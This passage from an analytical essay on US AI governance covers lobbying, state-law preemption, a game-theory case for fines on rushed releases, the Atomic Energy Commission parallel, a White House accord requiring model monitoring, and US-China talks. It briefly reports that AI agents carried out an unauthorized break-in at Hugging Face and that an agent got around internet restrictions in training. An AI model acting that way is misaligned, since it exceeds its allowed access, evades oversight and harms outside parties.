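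These sums are small for such companies. OpenAI's lobbying spending in 2025 was about 0.015 percent of its annualized revenue at the end of that year. The disclosures also don't show what the spending achieved. The clearest results so far concern chips, where Nvidia helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill in 2025. Nvidia's success also owed much to Huang's access to Trump, which the disclosures don't measure.

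Election spending is much larger. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates from both parties who favor light national rules on AI over separate state laws. Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

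Too many things affect an election for anyone to say which votes this money changed. Its main effect may be on politicians who never face an attack advertisement, because a legislator drafting an AI bill knows that a committee with $100 million may spend money to unseat her. Anthropic's donation reduces that pressure a little because it gives her an ally. It also means that AI companies now fund both sides of an argument over how to regulate them.

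### The campaign against state laws

The states acted on AI before Congress did, so the companies have worked hard to influence state law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom gave his own reasons, including that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, but these were close to the companies' reasons. A year later he signed SB 53, a much less demanding law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

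The companies' supporters have done worse in Congress. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried again with the defense bill at the end of the year and failed.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so these measures work by pressuring states, and a state willing to risk a lawsuit and do without the money can keep its law.

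Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act the same month, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The federal threat, industry lobbying and a wish for the two states' rules to match may all have contributed to the changes.

A single national rule would be easier for every lab to follow than fifty different ones, which is a good reason to want one. But it matters a great deal whether Congress passes that rule before or after it blocks state laws. The House bill of 2025 would have blocked state laws for a decade without replacing them with a federal safety standard. OpenAI now says it would accept mandatory federal testing together with an override of state laws on the same risks. That would be much better for the public than the House bill, if the tests are strict.

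### Who explains AI to the officials?

Officials depend on the industry for much of what they know about it. For example, the labs' Pentagon contracts require them to forecast the dangers of their own future models.

This dependence can lead the government to drop an idea before anyone has to lobby against it. At a July 2025 summit that Huang attended, Trump praised him and said he had considered breaking up Nvidia to increase competition. Trump admitted that he had not previously heard of the company or of Huang. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that aides told Trump a breakup would be difficult, and that he learned any new competitor would take years to catch up. During the same visit to Washington, Huang won permission to sell the H20 in China again.

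The advice on the breakup came from Trump's own staff and was probably correct. It also shows why expertise is a different kind of influence from a campaign donation. The other side can match a donation. But when nobody else can make a comparable chip, an honest description of the industry already favors Nvidia, and an official who wants a second opinion may struggle to find someone whom no AI company has employed or funded.

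### What the new Congress has said it will investigate

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, effective January 2027. Committee chairs can call hearings and usually issue subpoenas with only their own party's votes, so the administration will have to answer questions that a Republican majority could have chosen not to ask.

The equity stakes are a likely subject of congressional investigation. House and Senate Democrats had already asked for documents about the investments in MP Materials (a magnet maker in which the Pentagon bought $400 million of stock), Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals. They want to know what prevents the government's shareholdings from influencing its permits and rules, and what happens to public money if a company fails. DeHaven expects the new majority to pursue these questions. An obvious first step would be to ask for the notes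 that the court has kept sealed in the Intel lawsuit.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said his party would use its "full power to investigate any wrongdoing" by the administration, Nvidia's Jensen Huang or other Nvidia executives. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that," referring to putting profit ahead of national security, according to Hendrix's transcript. Senator Mark Warner asked what the administration had promised Nvidia's board, and Huang replied that Vance had been its point person, according to thinkbigpicture's *Jensen Huang gets bipartisan grilling*.

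Some Republicans want the same answers, and Ricketts has called for subpoenas to Nvidia's directors. Their support matters because hearings alone cannot undo much. A law requiring the government to sell its Intel shares, or to get Congress's approval before buying any more, would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Congress could more easily refuse to fund new stakes, though the Intel deal used grants that Congress had approved years earlier for another purpose.

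## Can a government restrain labs it relies on against foreign rivals?

Federal officials would find it harder to slow AI development than to change individual decisions at Intel or Nvidia, because they fear that a slowdown would let Chinese labs overtake American ones. The labs give a similar reason for not slowing down on their own. Thomas Hobbes described this kind of fear in *Leviathan* (1651), and his argument helps distinguish the problem Washington can solve alone from the one it can't.

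### Hobbes on why peaceful people arm

In chapter 13, Hobbes imagines a state of nature, in which no common power can enforce agreements. People there are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or with help. When two of them want something only one can have, each has reason to fear an attack. The most reasonable protection is to gain power over others before they become dangerous, which Hobbes calls anticipation.

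Hobbes thinks that only some people enjoy conquest and that others would gladly live within "modest bounds." But those who only defend themselves will not last long among conquerors, so the peaceful have to build up their power too. Promises to disarm are little help because, as he adds in the next chapter, whoever keeps such a promise first has no assurance that the other side will follow. His remedy is a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

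Hobbes thought states still lived in this condition, with their rulers like gladiators, "having their weapons pointing, and their eyes fixed on one another."

Congress can pass a law that binds both OpenAI and Anthropic, and courts can enforce it. Amodei argues that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would. A law could restrain those others if they were American. Export controls may slow Chinese companies, but no authority above the two governments can hold both countries to an agreement.

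A lab could escape American law only by leaving the country. In 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the rules there, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Leaving the United States would be much harder, because a lab would have to move its staff and computers and then get export licenses for new chips.

### Two labs and a fine

Suppose two American labs each decide whether to test a new model carefully or release it quickly. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the lab.

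| Lab A | Lab B | Payoffs without a fine | Payoffs with a fine of 2 for rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| rushes | careful | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 0 |
| careful | rushes | A 0, B 4 | A 0, B 2 |
| rushes | rushes | A 1, B 1 | A −1, B −1 |

Without a fine, Lab A does better by rushing whatever Lab B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. The same is true of B, so both rush and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they were careful. With a fine of 2 for rushing, A does better by being careful, because rushing would get it 2 instead of 3 if B is careful, and −1 instead of 0 if B rushes. The same is true of B, so both labs are careful and neither pays the fine.

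Each lab is better off with the fine, so a lab may sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. The labs need the government because neither could enforce a mutual promise to be careful, and because an agreement among competitors to delay their products might violate antitrust law.

The government also has to be able to recognize rushing. If inspectors caught only half of the labs that rushed, the expected fine would fall to 1, and being careful would no longer be the better choice.

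### Adding a foreign rival

Now suppose that the fine would prevent accidents and attacks whose harm to the public is 4. It would also slow American labs, because care takes time. If a foreign rival keeps rushing, America loses a lead worth 6 to the public, and if the rival is careful too, America loses nothing. A government that weighs only these two effects will impose the fine if the harm it prevents exceeds the expected loss from the smaller lead, which here means that the chance of the rival rushing is below two in three.

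| Situation | Chance that the rival rushes | Expected cost of the lost lead | Harm averted | Does the government impose the fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 90% | 5.4 | 4 | No |
| A promise that nobody can check | 70% | 4.2 | 4 | No |
| An agreement with inspections | 10% | 0.6 | 4 | Yes |

The agreement does even more good than the table suggests, because a careless Chinese system could also hurt Americans.

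Inspections can work without a sovereign to punish cheats. No court could have made the United States or the Soviet Union obey the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, but inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles. Either side could have resumed building them if it caught the other cheating, and that threat partly replaced punishment by a sovereign. For AI, inspectors would have to discover a secret training run before it produced a decisive lead. With Chinese labs about seven months behind American ones, discovering a run within a few weeks would probably leave time to respond.

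The government's weighing of delay against harm can also change without any agreement. A test that delays a release by two weeks gives foreign rivals much less of an advantage than one that takes a year, and a serious accident would persuade officials that they had underestimated the harm. So a race doesn't by itself justify rejecting a particular safety rule. Officials would need to estimate how much delay the rule causes and how much harm it prevents, and they have rarely published either estimate.

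### How reliance can weaken restraint

An old legal principle holds that nobody should be judge in his own case. If Congress asked federal agencies whether a new American model was safe enough to release, several would have a conflict of interest. The Pentagon wants the best models on its networks, and the Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad.

Trump has another reason to avoid strict rules, which is that they could reduce the industry's value. In November 2026 he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If the fine in the example also cost investors 5, and the government counted that loss in full, the government would reject the fine even with an inspected agreement, because 5.6 is more than 4. An agreement with China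 would therefore not overcome this objection.

Abiri thinks several countries are dropping their safety rules for fear that the others will pull ahead, and that this makes them all more vulnerable. He calls this mistake "mutually assured deregulation," a play on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because neither would survive.

He finds no gain in security from deregulation in any of three periods, which he takes from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the Senate. In the near term, he expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation, which rules on labeling and liability could reduce. Later, models could guide groups with modest resources through making a biological weapon, unless governments screen orders for synthetic DNA and evaluate the models. Further ahead, developers racing to build artificial general intelligence might deploy systems they can't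 control.

If Abiri is right that a country makes itself less safe by deregulating, it should keep its rules whatever China does, without waiting for a treaty. His biological example only partly supports this. An American rule can make American models safer, but a terrorist could download a foreign open-weight model instead, so how much harm the rule prevents also depends on other countries. Abiri's argument is stronger for accidents caused by American systems, which domestic rules can address directly.

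A country's rivals may also mistake its safety proposals for attempts to gain an advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent manages relations with China and set up talks on AI risk with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury also helped write the November rule on rented chips. If Bessent proposes joint limits, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect another attempt to slow China down.

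Bessent's remarks encourage that suspicion. He told CNBC on November 20 that "any SI-based attack" comes from foreign models, mostly Chinese ones, and that the best defense is for American labs to stay at the frontier. (SI is the administration's term for AI.) He was wrong about the attacks, because American models had also carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in 2026, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

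### How reliance can strengthen it

A government that works closely with the labs can learn about dangers early. The labs' Pentagon contracts require forecasts of what future models might do, and people with security clearances can discuss details that neither side would publish. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed findings that led the National Security Agency to urge "immediate" upgrades to cryptography standards. The White House said on December 3 that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Both statements may be right, because replacing encryption across many systems takes years.

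Reliance also gives officials leverage. They have already held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hashim and colleagues describe government approval before release as the Trump administration's current approach. Without contracts and security-cleared staff inside the labs, the government would have found it harder to decide which models to stop.

But officials can use leverage for purposes other than safety. In February the Pentagon, the agency with the most experience of using Claude in classified work, used it to try to remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

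Access doesn't guarantee understanding either. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, said oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful. "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing," she told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### The Atomic Energy Commission

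The United States has tried to both promote and regulate an industry before. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to control nuclear technology, including weapons production. In 1954 a new law let private companies build nuclear power plants and required the commission both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. Officials worried that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop civilian nuclear power first.

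The commission had excellent information about the risks of reactors. A study it published in 1957 estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident, because companies would not build plants otherwise. In the mid-1960s the commission's experts updated the study for larger reactors and found that an accident could be much worse. The commission did not release the update until 1973. By then, some researchers at its own laboratories doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work as designed.

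The government therefore did learn from its closeness to the industry, as supporters of reliance would expect. But the commission's duty to promote nuclear power gave it a reason to keep bad news from the public, so outsiders could not press it to act on what it knew.

In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to a separate agency. The new regulator took on many of the old staff, along with their expertise and some of their habits. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator.

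Splitting an agency is therefore useful but not enough. AI regulators would have a harder job than nuclear regulators in one respect, because a reactor stays in one place for decades and its design changes slowly. An AI regulator that kept its distance from the labs could quickly lose track of what their models can do. The best arrangement would probably put government testers inside the labs but have them report to an agency with no responsibility for exports, purchases or share prices.

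### Promises and pauses at the labs

Anthropic once promised to stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the table of the two labs, a company that pauses without such a lead risks ending up with 0. Anthropic's closest competitors included OpenAI and Google, so an American law requiring adequate safeguards at all three could have removed much of that risk.

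Later that year, labs paused voluntarily. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks, Axios reported. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped again after an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run, according to Press Trust of India.

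The two-lab game seems to predict that nobody would do this, but a lab that causes an accident can lose a great deal through lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. If a lab expects rushing to lower its payoff by 2 because of these losses, it will be careful even without a fine. This probably explains why the pauses came after incidents that had embarrassed the labs or could have exposed them to legal trouble. Labs have much less of this motive to prevent harm that nobody can trace to a particular model, or a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

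OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to resume. Outsiders had to take its word that the new safeguards were good enough, and a competitor considering its own pause had no way to check that OpenAI had stopped.

The international tools that lab employees requested in their July petition would be more dependable if they let each side check that the others had slowed down. The government, in deciding whether to restrain its labs, would then face less risk of a rival racing ahead undetected.

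### The government's answer

Other people want to stop frontier development now. In December, the new advocacy group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign for a complete halt, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast."

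The 1980s campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together, with each able to check that the other had stopped. A halt in America alone would be much harder to defend to anyone who thinks China would continue. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, which supports a short pause better than an indefinite one.

Trump has mostly rejected these requests. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. His main domestic measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on September 29 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

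The companies that signed the White House AI accord agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would assess the same controls, and an independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or require a single testing method. The signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

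The accord closely resembles the rules for company accounts that Congress tightened in 2002 after the fraud at the energy company Enron. Those rules also rely on internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But a public company breaks the law if it ignores them, a federally supervised body inspects its auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no such penalties, so a lab that rushes while the others are careful can still expect to gain an advantage.

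The accord could still do some good. If an auditor finds a fault, the company's directors can no longer claim ignorance, and investors or courts may later hold them responsible for what they knew. The companies agreed to deadlines that the White House announced on December 3. They have until December 31 to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can easily check whether the companies hire auditors, but judging the quality of the audits will be much harder unless the companies publish the results.

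### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the break with Anthropic.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government, so its report is due in February 2027. It is also reviewing how companies tell agencies about hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Clayton put in charge of super intelligence task force*. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force has told the labs to report incidents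 and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

Trump's announcement also told the Force to keep America in the lead in AI. Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high," and that being first would help the country deal with the dangers. He may be right that the country with the best models can defend itself better. But his officials have to promote American leadership and also advise on limits to it, much like the Atomic Energy Commission. Michael's position is especially awkward because his department buys from the labs and is in a lawsuit with one of them.

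According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. He knows a similar body, FINRA, from his time as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. American stockbrokers fund FINRA, which writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. It works because the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong, and because the commission supervises it. An AI body could impose the fines the accord lacks if Congress gave it those powers, but it would add little if labs could leave whenever they disliked a decision.

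### What the talks with China have produced

On September 24, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that American and Chinese officials had held their first AI dialogue of the year. Over the next two days, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that Beijing kept the term "AI."

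On September 29, Trump said he did not want to work with Chinese President Xi Jinping on governing AI, Cybernews reported. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails." He did not say what these would cover or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent described the most specific result, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in any military decisions that AI makes and not to let it act alone in "major military actions." VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

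In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary of the meeting. The new understanding is broader but less definite. Its effect depends largely on what counts as "major." It might rule out an AI system that launches a war but still allow a drone to select and kill one soldier, which Anthropic's contract limits would have forbidden Claude to do. Hegseth could probably carry out the plans he announced on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command without breaking the understanding.

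TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be very difficult because a ship that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from a satellite as one that doesn't. Inspectors could more easily verify a limit on the size of training runs by tracking chips and electricity, but both governments would find such a limit much harder to accept.

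The incident channel is more promising in the short term because it requires neither side to give up much. If an American lab's agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, Washington would want Beijing to know that the attack was not an act of war. Hobbes's problem of who keeps a promise first matters less when each side already has its own reason to keep it.

Before the summit, Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether they did, or whether officials held the separate exchange planned for November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

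### Three bills for a new regulator

Congress could give the government the authority the accord lacks. By early December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Other main powers |
|---|---|---|
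| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the labs | Safety standards, liability for harm to outsiders, and limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A license before any release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the fine in the example. It would let federal officials limit how fast the capabilities of labs' models grow, or how much goes into developing them. Officials could also require a minimum level of human oversight, and so bar labs from fully automating their research. Because these rules would apply to every American frontier lab, a company that obeyed them would not fall behind a domestic competitor.

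None of the bills would bind China. A cautious legislator could address this by allowing officials to loosen the limits if a rival's progress threatened the American lead, and to tighten them once an agreement made the rival's work easier to check. But a department under industry pressure might always find a reason to loosen them.

Choosing the Commerce Department increases that danger. Commerce promotes AI exports and arranged the government's stake in Intel, so Congress would be combining regulation and promotion in one department, half a century after it separated them for nuclear power. Commerce does have a practical advantage because it includes the federal center that already evaluates AI models, but Congress could move the center's staff to an independent agency.

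Trump could also veto any bill. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. So far the SAFE AI Act, with one Republican backer, is the only bipartisan bill of the three.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Trump signed it in March 2027, its main rules would not start until September 2028. The commerce secretary, however, would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders halting dangerous work. For those 18 months, the secretary would be responsible both for selling American AI abroad and for deciding when work on it was too dangerous to continue.
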